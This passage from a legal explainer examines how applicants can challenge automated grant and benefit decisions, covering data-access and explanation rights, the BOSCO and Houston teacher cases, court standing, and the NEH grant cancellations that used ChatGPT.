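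The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, at least when software alone decides. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an agency to inform people even if the system only assists an official. But the grant agency's system is probably not high-risk, so if an officer read the application, neither law clearly requires the agency to tell the applicant about the model.

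French law is stricter. Every individual decision that an authority bases on an algorithm must include a notice saying so, even if an official made the final choice. A fully automated decision is void without this notice.

None of these rules requires the letter to name the model release or the rubric version. For those details she has to ask, and what she gets depends on the route she chooses:

| Route | Who may use it | Only if software alone decided? | What it yields | What ran, or what should have run? |
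|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of personal data (EU and UK) | People, not organisations | No | Her text, marks and comments | What ran, if the agency stored it |
| Explanation under the GDPR | People, not organisations | Yes, as a rule | An account of how the result came about | What ran, in the agency's words |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | People affected by certain high-risk systems | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Often only what should have run |
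| French disclosure duty | Anyone who receives an individual decision, probably including organisations | No | The parameters and weights applied to the case | What ran, in the agency's words |
| UK safeguards for automated decisions | People, not organisations | Yes, or nearly | Information about the decision and a human review | What ran, in the agency's words |
| Freedom of information | Usually anyone | No | Documents, unless an exemption applies | Depends on the document |

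### A copy of her own data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of the data that an organisation processes about her, however it reached its decision. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice clarified how far this goes for an assessment in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam. The court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions are not.

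By analogy, the applicant can probably get the text of her proposal as the model received it, her four marks, the full comments and anything the programme officer wrote about her. The rubric and the prompt are more like exam questions, so she probably can't get them this way. The marks alone would still help a great deal, because anyone who knows the version 7 weights could redo the sum.

She may also be able to check whether the officer opened her file. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the same court held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. If nobody opened her file between the model's run and the refusal, the agency skipped the human step it had promised.

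An agency has a month to answer such a request and can take two more if the request is complex. The applicant's 30 days to appeal will be over by then, so she should send the request and lodge the appeal on the same day.

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a university that submitted a proposal has no right of access. The researcher named in the proposal can still ask for the data about herself, such as the mark for her track record. A company whose proposal names nobody cannot get any data this way.

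### The refused phone contract

A person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her too poor a risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including her score, indicated very good credit.

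In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company owed her a better explanation or at least better reasons for withholding one. The company provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had already done enough. CK went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what she needed:

- the personal data that went into the score
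- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- the scores that the same rule produced for other people in the six months before and after hers

The last item would have let her check the explanation. If people with similar data had received quite different scores, the company could not have used the formula it had given her.

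The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described, the company had to explain the difference. This ruling is the closest European law comes to addressing the grant applicant's question, because a description of version 7 is not an adequate answer if the agency ran version 6.

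However, CK did not get everything on the expert's list. The court held that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be a sufficient explanation, because it would be too hard to understand. It suggested that telling her how the result would have changed with different data might be enough. She therefore has a right to a true explanation but little means of checking that it is true.

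An applicant can use an explanation of the kind the court suggested to work out which version the agency ran. Suppose the grant agency tells her that a mark of 60 for her track record, instead of 40, would have raised her total by 6 points. Since 6 is 30 percent of 20, track record must have counted for 30 percent, as in version 6. Under version 7 the increase would have been 3 points. This works only if the agency calculates the figure from the configuration it ran. If a clerk takes the weight from the published policy, the answer will be 3 points whichever version the agency ran.

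The company had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. So if the right to an explanation applied to the grant agency's decision, the agency couldn't refuse one simply by citing its supplier's trade secrets.

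### When a human signature removes the right

That right normally covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". An applicant who scored 55 is in a better position to use it than the one who scored 61, because the agency's rules don't require anyone to read a proposal that scored 55. The applicant who scored 61 will be told that the right doesn't apply because a programme officer read her proposal.

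If the officer approved the model's scores without really reviewing them, the agency is probably wrong about the law, because such decisions still count as solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice also held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. To show that either rule applies, the applicant needs evidence of how the officer worked, and most of it is in the agency's records. Her right to an explanation therefore depends on a fact she would need the explanation to discover. The times at which staff opened her file are the best evidence she can get for herself.

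Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the test more explicit by defining a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act lets organisations automate more decisions than before, but when a decision is significant, they must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. The Act also limits a request for personal data to what a "reasonable and proportionate" search can find. An agency with scattered logs could more easily argue that a search is disproportionate than one that keeps a single record per case, so the limit gives agencies a slight incentive to keep poor records.

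Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem because it applies to decisions based on a system's output even if an official took part. It covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those for essential benefits, when the person believes that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This may be useful to a benefits claimant once the Act's high-risk rules apply to these systems in December 2027, but it is a weak check on the procedure. An agency could answer that the system scores each claim against the official criteria and that a caseworker then decides, which would be true whichever version of the criteria the system used.

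France's duty to disclose is much more precise. On request, an authority must tell the person how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which operations it carried out, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person's case. In the invented case, the agency would have to give the applicant her four marks and the weights it actually used, so she could do the sum herself.

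The French rule fits a points system better than a language model. An applicant would learn nothing from a large model's 235 billion parameters, and nobody can say how much weight the model gave to a sentence about her career. The agency could reasonably disclose the rubric's weights, the prompt and the settings instead. The rule also has exceptions for matters such as public security. An official can copy the weights from the policy rather than from the case record, so she should ask for the record too.

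### The Spanish electricity discount

Freedom of information laws usually let anyone, including universities and companies, ask for public documents. Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, applied such a law to an automated benefits decision in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

Poorer households in Spain can apply to their electricity company for a discount. The company enters their details into BOSCO, a government program that checks whether they qualify and returns a green or red flag. The company must follow the flag. BOSCO gives no reasons unless it can't complete the check.

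The government required existing recipients to apply again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by FSFE, a group that campaigns for open software, reports that close to 1.5 million people were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme. The new conditions were stricter, so the fall alone doesn't show that BOSCO was faulty. But Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, heard from rejected applicants who seemed to qualify. One was a retired widow who had applied under the income test but, according to FSFE, was entitled to the discount even with an income above the limit.

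Civio asked for the program's documentation and source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and the test results in February 2019 but refused the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that attackers could study it to reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant had suffered domestic violence.

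It also argued that nobody needed the code, because the law sets out who qualifies and a rejected customer should prove that she meets those conditions, not that the program malfunctioned. This argument has some merit, since the widow wanted her discount and could in principle have won it without anyone examining BOSCO. But a customer who sees only a red flag doesn't know which condition she supposedly failed, and even if she wins, the program will go on rejecting other widows.

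The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio in September 2025. It found that a description of what the program was meant to do was not enough, because only the code would let someone check in detail that its instructions matched the law. The court gave little weight to the intellectual property claim, since the state had created the program for a public purpose and wasn't competing in a market. The government could also attach conditions to the release, such as a ban on sharing the code. The court reasoned that disclosure makes any program somewhat more vulnerable, so accepting the security argument without weighing it against the public interest would have exempted all source code from the disclosure law. The judges added that outside scrutiny can uncover security flaws.

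The ruling is binding only in Spain. FSFE contrasts it with a Dutch case in which the parliament kept the code of its own video app secret, and notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access to source code even though a 2016 law treats it as a public document. The Spanish outcome also depended on the fact that BOSCO belongs to the state and decides on help for poor households, so a company that supplies a secret language model for research grants would have a stronger claim to confidentiality.

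Even with full access to the code, Civio couldn't confirm that the same code had rejected the widow unless it also had dated versions or a hash recorded at the time. Without either, it could still run her details through the code, and a green flag would show that the program, the data or the record had changed.

Civio won the right to see the code in 2025 but still didn't have it at the end of that year, according to its *Management Report 2025*. However, Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says the organisation had already reported serious errors in BOSCO in 2019. This supports the view of Rieke and colleagues that simple scrutiny of a system's policies, inputs and outputs is often enough to find important faults.

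### Asking for the right document

If the grant applicant asks for "the rubric for this year's call", she will get version 7 from the policy folder. To find out what the agency actually did, she should ask for the rubric file that the software sent to the model with her application, the hash recorded at that moment, and the log entries for the run. If the agency replies that it holds no such records, then it has no evidence that it used version 7.

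In Britain an applicant would need to make two requests: a data protection request for her own personal data, which the Freedom of Information Act exempts, and a freedom of information request for the rubric, which usually isn't personal data. The agency might refuse to release the rubric on commercial grounds, but it would have to weigh these against the public interest. Its case for refusing is weaker once the round is over, particularly if it will use a new rubric next year. She may be unable to get a supplier's logs if the supplier doesn't hold them on the agency's behalf, which is another reason for the contract to specify who holds them.

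### Teachers who could not check their scores

In the United States, people can sometimes claim information under the Constitution, which forbids the state to take someone's property without a fair procedure. Houston's teachers did this in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District, which a federal court in Texas considered in 2017.

The school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS. The software estimated how much a teacher had improved pupils' test results, compared with the progress a statistical model predicted. The district used low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, even from the district, which did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert could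 not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher would have.

Known mistakes were hard to correct too. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one teacher's score on its own, because changing that teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility".

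The district asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. The judge dismissed the teachers' claim that the method was too poor to be lawful, because the constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose. But he let them go to trial on the claim that they had no fair way to check their scores. Under earlier case law, a teacher who may be fired must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. A typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and nobody outside SAS could tell without the formulas and the code.

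The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body bases such important decisions on algorithms too secret for a fair procedure, the remedy is to strike down the policy. It seems sensible to let a supplier keep its model secret but bar the agency from then using it to dismiss people. In the Austrian and Spanish cases, the aim was to preserve both the system and the person's rights by controlling who sees the secret material.

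The two sides settled later in 2017, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. The decision is a pretrial ruling by one trial court and doesn't bind other courts. It also rested on the teachers' property interest in their jobs. American courts recognise a similar interest in welfare benefits that someone already receives, but an applicant for a discretionary research grant usually has none, so the argument would help the Arkansas home-care recipients far more than the grant applicant.

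### A letter that can be checked

Most of these disputes could have been shorter if the first letter had contained the evidence. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that agencies must design "contestability", the ability to challenge a decision effectively, into a system from the start. They made their recommendations after a workshop with officials, technology companies and advocates, and wanted binding federal standards that built on a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but an agency can adopt most of their advice without such an order.

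They recommend telling people whenever software made a decision wholly or partly, which avoids the dispute about human involvement. The notice should explain how the agency reached the decision and what someone must present to contest it. For the invented case, it might read like this:

> We have refused your application because it scored 61 and the pass mark is 65. The language model named in our call scored it once, on 14 May at 10.32, using version 7 of our rubric, which is entry 12 in the public manifest. The model gave you 70 for method (weight 30%), 80 for public benefit (35%), 40 for track record (15%) and 60 for budget (20%). A programme officer opened your application on 2 June and did not change the score. You can download the text that the model received, its full comments and a signed receipt for the case record. You can appeal within 30 days, and you do not have to prove that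 the software made a mistake. We will keep the full record until your appeal is over.

With a pocket calculator, the applicant could find that these marks add up to 67, not 61.

The agency can generate such letters automatically from its case records, so 4,000 of them would cost little more than the current letters. The software must take the version number and the weights from the record of the run, not from a standard template.

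Landau and colleagues also recommend that the same input should produce the same output when someone challenges a decision, which requires the agency to keep every version of the system, including the model's parameters. Taken literally, this would rule out most language models that agencies rent from a supplier. They accept this because they think agencies shouldn't use techniques that people can't contest where the right to contest matters. For a research grant, a stored answer that an expert can check token by token seems an acceptable substitute, but the stricter rule is better for a benefit that someone lives on.

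They also recommend that contractors not be allowed to use trade secrecy to block a challenge. And they say applicants should be able to present legally relevant facts that the software doesn't consider, because the legal criteria take precedence over the program. For example, an applicant with few earlier grants might have spent five years caring for a parent, which the rubric doesn't cover.

They would also have agencies test these safeguards on realistic cases before launch. The grant agency could score 20 old proposals with the wrong rubric on purpose, mix them with 20 scored correctly, and give the resulting letters to people who have never worked there. If those people can't pick out any of the faulty cases, even with the downloads, real applicants won't be able to either.

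## Bringing a case on the suspicion that a different model or rubric was used

If the agency won't show which rubric it used, the applicant who scored 61 can ask a court to decide whether the agency acted unlawfully by scoring her proposal with version 6. She first has to show that she may sue and that there is a decision for the court to review. Then she has to persuade the judge that an agency breaks the law by departing from its own rubric, and prove that this agency did. The law is mostly on her side on the first three points, but not on the proof.

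### Who may sue

Someone who loses a benefit can easily show that the decision harmed her. The seven people who sued in Arkansas had lost hours of care. A grant applicant has more difficulty showing harm, because she never had the grant and might have been turned down under any rubric.

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville (1993), the Supreme Court applied this rule to competitions. The city had reserved 10 percent of its contract spending for firms owned by minorities or women. An association of contractors sued without showing that any member would have won one of the reserved contracts. The Court held that the injury was the inability to compete on an equal footing, so the members only had to be able and ready to bid.

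This reasoning fits the applicant well if the agency used version 6 for her and version 7 for most of the others. If it used version 6 for all 4,000, everyone competed under the same rule, and she would have to argue that the old weights put people with short track records at a disadvantage that the agency had promised to reduce. A court might not accept this as the same kind of injury, because the Jacksonville case was about unequal treatment.

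The Court limited the idea in Texas v. Lesage (1999). The University of Texas had rejected a man for a doctoral programme, and he sued for damages because it had considered race. The Court held that the university could defeat that claim by proving it would have rejected him anyway. The applicant should therefore ask for a new assessment rather than compensation.

English courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which a rejected applicant plainly has. Campaigners often qualify too. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a pressure group, won a case against British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although its members had no money at stake. In Australia, the main statute on judicial review lets people sue if a decision adversely affects their interests. Outside that statute, courts require a "special interest" that goes beyond intellectual or emotional concern. A rejected applicant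 would pass either Australian test, but a group worried about AI in grant-making might not.

A recent American case shows the difference between having a grant and hoping for one. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, and some of those affected sued. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that people whose grants had ended had standing because they had lost money. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, told its members that membership organisations could sue if they documented harm to at least one member. But the judge had already dismissed claims about closed programmes, staff cuts and their effects on future funding. The plaintiffs appealed against that dismissal, and the appeal court scheduled a hearing for 29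 May 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (2026).

### A decision that a court can review

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, a court reviews only "final agency action", which means action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A score of 61 is an intermediate step, so the applicant has to challenge the refusal and argue that it was based on a score from the wrong rubric.

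The agency may reply that Congress gave it discretion over how to spend the money. In Lincoln v. Vigil (1993) the Supreme Court refused to review a health agency's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had provided a lump sum without saying how to divide it. The applicant can answer that she is asking the court only to check whether the agency applied the criteria it announced, not to choose between projects. American courts have accepted that an agency's own rules can supply a standard for review if the agency meant to bind itself.

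English courts have since 1967 reviewed payment schemes that have no basis in statute, so they would probably review a refused grant. Review is harder to get in Australia, where the main review statute covers only decisions made "under an enactment". In Griffith University v Tang (2005), the High Court held that a university's exclusion of a doctoral student was not such a decision. Many grant programmes rest on government policy alone, so their applicants have to use other routes, where the available grounds are narrower.

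An Australian court may also find that a computer-generated letter was not a decision. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that offered to settle his debt for about A$839,000. He paid, and the office then said the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. In 2018 two of three federal judges agreed with the office, holding that a decision requires a mental process and that no official had decided to waive the interest. An agency could try the same argument about a refusal that nobody had considered, but this would be risky because the application would still be pending and a court could order the agency to decide it. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

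In the United States the applicant also has to choose the right court. A law called the Tucker Act sends claims based on a contract with the federal government to the Court of Federal Claims, at least when they exceed $10,000. That court can award money but generally can't cancel an unlawful decision. The Supreme Court made two emergency orders in 2025 that pushed many grant disputes towards it:

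- In Department of Education v. California, a district judge had ordered the government to resume paying cancelled grants. The Supreme Court suspended the order because the Administrative Procedure Act does not let a district court enforce "a contractual obligation to pay money".
- In National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association, the justices split four to one to four. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the outcome, thought that challenges to the cancellations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but that a district court could probably review the internal guidance behind them.

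Both orders concerned people who already had grants. A rejected applicant has no grant agreement to enforce, so her case should belong in a district court, as long as she asks for a lawful assessment and not for the money. Lower courts still draw this distinction. Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* that in August 2026 an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out. Someone who won a grant and lost it when the agency rescored her proposal might have to sue in one court over the rubric and in another for the money.

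### Whether an agency must follow its own rubric

The American rule comes from Accardi v. Shaughnessy (1954). Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport, had asked an immigration board to let him stay. Regulations required the board to use its own judgement. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had in effect already told the board what to decide by circulating a list of "unsavory characters" that included Accardi. The Supreme Court held that the government had to follow its regulations while they were in force, and gave him a hearing to prove his allegation. He failed to prove it. The trial judge found that the board members had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Supreme Court accepted that finding.

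The rule is weaker for informal guidance. In Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), a benefits official wrongly told a woman that she didn't qualify and failed to advise her to apply in writing, as the agency's claims manual required. She lost months of benefits. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force, so she was not entitled to the money just because the official had failed to follow it.

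The applicant's case therefore depends partly on where the agency put version 7. A rubric in a regulation binds the agency, one in an internal handbook may not, and one in a public call for applications falls somewhere between the two. The federal rules on grants, as they stood in 2024, required agencies to announce their criteria and any differences in their weight, which would help her argue that the announcement was more than guidance. A published cryptographic commitment would also help, because an agency that had committed to one exact file could hardly claim that it meant to remain free to use another.

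British law is more favourable to her. In Lumba (2011), the Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered deporting them. From 2006 to 2008 it secretly applied a different policy and detained nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held that the detention was unlawful. What the Home Office did is very close to announcing version 7 and using version 6.

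In Mandalia (2015) the Home Office refused to extend an Indian student's visa because his bank statements covered 22 days instead of the required 28. Its internal instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence in such cases, but they didn't ask. The Supreme Court ruled for the student even though he hadn't known about the instructions. A public body must follow its policy unless it has a good reason not to, and accidentally loading the wrong model or rubric is not a good reason.

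Even a clear breach may not get the applicant a remedy if it made no difference to the outcome. The two men in Lumba received £1 each because the Home Office would also have detained them under its published policy. American courts disregard harmless errors, and the Supreme Court held in Shinseki v. Sanders (2009) that the person challenging a decision normally has to show the harm. In England, a court must usually refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different.

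When the score is a fixed calculation, it is easy to check whether the wrong weights harmed the applicant. An applicant with 50 on all four criteria scores 50 under any weights, so the wrong weights alone did no harm. For an applicant with marks of 70, 80, 40 and 60, the wrong weights turn a pass into a refusal. But if the old rubric also changed the marks, nobody knows what version 7 would have produced. Suppose the proposal fails in 70 percent of re-runs under version 7. An English judge would probably not call that "highly likely", so the applicant could still get a new assessment. An American judge might say that the applicant hasn't shown harm, or might treat the lost 30 percent chance as the harm.

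### What courts assume about officials and computers

Courts presume that officials did their job properly. The US Supreme Court stated this presumption of regularity in 1926, in a case about the sale of confiscated German patents, and said that overcoming it takes clear evidence. The rule is reasonable because an agency that makes thousands of decisions a week can't call a witness for every routine step. But loading the right rubric is a routine step, so the presumption applies to the step the applicant wants to question.

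American judges also normally decide such cases on the administrative record, a file that the agency compiles itself. If it contains the policy document for version 7 and a score of 61, it will look complete. She can argue that the record leaves out something the decision-makers considered, since it has to include everything they did. Or she can ask for discovery, in which the agency must hand over other documents and its officials may have to answer questions under oath. Courts usually want a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before they allow discovery.

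The first request can lead to the second, as it did in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced a citizenship question for the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to protect voting rights. After a challenge, the government added more than 12,000 pages to its record. These showed that Ross had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for an agency to make the request. The Supreme Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too early, but that the new pages justified it in hindsight. It concluded that the official reason was contrived.

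The applicant should therefore begin with the record. The agency literally considered the rubric file that the software sent with her proposal, so she can ask for it without accusing anyone of bad faith.

In Britain, public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court a full and accurate explanation of their decision. The best-known statement of this duty comes from a 1986 case about a student who was refused a grant by Lancashire County Council. Lord Donaldson said that the authority should put its cards "face upwards on the table", since it holds most of the cards at the start. But officials choose which documents to disclose, and the other side can rarely question those officials in court. The duty works better against concealment than against honest mistakes, because an official who relies on a wrong version label will sincerely tell the court that the agency used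 a version it did not use.

English courts also presume that a computer works unless someone produces evidence that it doesn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule because it seemed impractical, and courts went back to the presumption. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls shown by its accounting system, Horizon. Many of them couldn't prove that the software was at fault because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. Eventually 555 of them sued together and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In 2019 a judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and courts and Parliament later overturned hundreds of convictions.

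In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption. The request concerned criminal trials, so a reform limited to them would not directly change a judicial review about a grant. The applicant's problem also differs slightly from that of the Post Office's victims, because her agency's computer may have worked perfectly with the wrong file. Even so, if the log lists version 7, a judge who presumes that the log is reliable will need some reason to question it.

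### Needing evidence to get evidence

Under these rules, to start a case in an American court, an applicant must state facts that make her suspicion plausible. To see more than the agency's file, she needs signs that the file is incomplete or that officials behaved improperly. To win, she needs clear evidence. The agency holds the documents that could provide all this, and she gets them only after passing the first stages, so she may need the documents in order to get them. Her letter helps little, since even a score that fits version 6 much better than version 7 justifies only a weak suspicion.

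The Supreme Court has denied discovery to people who lacked evidence that discovery might have given them. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), men charged with dealing crack cocaine suspected that federal prosecutors were singling out black suspects. They produced a list of 24 cases from one year, all with black defendants. The Court refused them discovery because they had not identified similar suspects of other races whom the prosecutors had not prosecuted. Courts trust prosecutors more than they trust most agencies, so a grant applicant might not have to show as much.

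A claimant can improve her chances by requesting her own data and public documents before she sues. She can also ask the court for only a few records, such as one rubric file and the hash from one run. The agency can retrieve those in minutes, so judges should require much less evidence before ordering it to do so than they would for a demand for every email about the scoring system. That demand would take the agency weeks to meet, and a judge may reasonably want good evidence first.

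None of this helps if the agency has no record of the run. Some people argue that the agency should then have to prove that it followed its procedure. The idea that a party who withholds evidence should bear the risk is old. In 1722 an English goldsmith refused to return a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found, and the judge told the jury to assume that it was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. A closer precedent is the EU Court of Justice's Danfoss ruling of 1989. Employees of a Danish company couldn't tell how their pay supplements were calculated, and women earned 6.85 percent less on average than men. The court held that the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate, because otherwise the women could never have enforced their right to equal pay.

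The counterargument is that a missing record usually results from carelessness or a routine deletion schedule, and is weak evidence of which rubric the agency used. If the logs of a whole round disappeared, every refused applicant could win, which would hurt people with better proposals. In Schaffer v. Weast (2005), parents who disputed a school's plan for their disabled child argued that the school should bear the burden of proof because it had more information. The US Supreme Court left the burden on the parents, partly because the law already addressed this imbalance by requiring schools to share their records.

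That answer works only if the records exist. Shifting the burden of proof to the agency seems fair when it had a duty to keep the record, or deleted it after the applicant complained. The remedy should be a new assessment under version 7, not an automatic grant, so that no applicant gets money her proposal didn't merit. Rescoring one application costs very little, so an honest agency that lost a log would suffer little.

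### The cancelled humanities grants

American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is so far the clearest example of a court uncovering how officials used a language model in grant decisions. NEH normally sends a proposal to expert reviewers, its staff, a council of private citizens and finally its chair. The 1,400 grants at issue, worth more than $100 million, had all passed this review.

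In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH's staff rated its grants since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. They rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high", according to the plaintiffs' *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came to NEH from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had any experience with grants.

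Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh read none of the applications.

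ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, saying that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, because the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". Almost any humanities project relates in some way to diversity when the term is undefined, so there was no standard for calling these answers wrong.

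Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that some of the explanations gave no reason to cancel a grant, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE then sent the letters from an address outside NEH, signed with McDonald's typed name. One version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. By 3 April, 97 percent of the agency's active grants had been cancelled, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

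The people who sued in May 2025 therefore didn't know how DOGE had chosen their grants. They found out in stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The judge blocks the cancellations for the time being, with no details yet about ChatGPT |
| Later in 2025 | The government files a few dozen NEH documents as its complete record |
| 18 December 2025 | The judge finds the record incomplete and orders discovery |
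| January 2026 | The government produces about 3,700 more documents |
| 5 February 2026 | The judge orders it to hand over 96 documents that it had withheld as privileged |
| 6 March 2026 | The plaintiffs ask for judgment, and the spreadsheets become public |
| 7 May 2026 | The judge rules for the plaintiffs |
| 6 July 2026 | The government appeals |

The first record contained 27 documents by McMahon's count, or 23 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. None of them explained who had selected the grants or by what criteria. The record also held nothing from DOGE, although McDonald had stated under oath that DOGE took part. These gaps were enough for the judge to order more documents, including a shared spreadsheet that officials had used to review the grants. The plaintiffs did not first have to prove that anyone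 had used AI. The new documents and the officials' testimony then revealed the prompt, the missing definition and the reliance on short descriptions.

The government argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims and that McDonald had made the final decisions. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported that it also defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular views. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

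She held that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. They violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE had singled out projects for the views it saw in them and for their association with the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had selected grants by characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Finally, Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH's grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

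NEH had begun to restore grants by the end of June, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The government's appeal is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the question on appeal as whether targeting grants on subjects such as race and gender violated equal protection.

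The plaintiffs won on constitutional and statutory grounds. The ruling did not rest on a departure from a declared rubric, because DOGE had never announced one. The plaintiffs also claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act that the government cancelled the grants without considering them individually, but the judge did not decide that claim. Some of the plaintiffs conceded that the Supreme Court's 2025 orders seemed to rule it out. If NEH's own chair had scored the grants with an undeclared but neutral rubric, none of the three holdings would have helped the plaintiffs.

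The ruling on the record is more useful to the grant applicant. If her agency's file contains her score but not the rubric given to the model, she can argue, as the plaintiffs did, that the file doesn't explain the decision. But the plaintiffs also had strong circumstantial evidence, because nobody could believe that officials had carefully reconsidered 1,400 grants and then sent nearly identical letters within three days. Her single score of 61, by contrast, looks like the ordinary result of a properly run assessment.

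## What appeal boards can examine and order

The applicant who scored 61 has 30 days to appeal, and an appeal board will usually suit her better than a court. An appeal costs little, she may not need a lawyer, and many boards receive the agency's file automatically, so she doesn't first have to show that something went wrong. How much the board can do for her depends on its powers:

| Type of board | What it asks | What it can order |
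|---|---|---|
| Decides afresh | What is the right decision? | A new decision in place of the agency's |
| Sends cases back | Did the agency make a mistake? | A new decision by the agency |
| Considers procedural errors only | Did the agency follow its procedure? | Usually a new evaluation at most |

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal hears appeals against many federal decisions and decides each case afresh. It looks for the "correct or preferable" decision and can confirm the agency's decision, change it, replace it or send it back with directions. The agency must give the tribunal its reasons and the relevant documents within 28 days.

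The US Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from companies that lost a federal contract, can only recommend that the agency redo its evaluation. It often does so when the agency didn't follow the criteria it announced to bidders. The applicant's complaint is almost the same, but the office doesn't normally hear disputes about grants.

### Appeals against a refused grant

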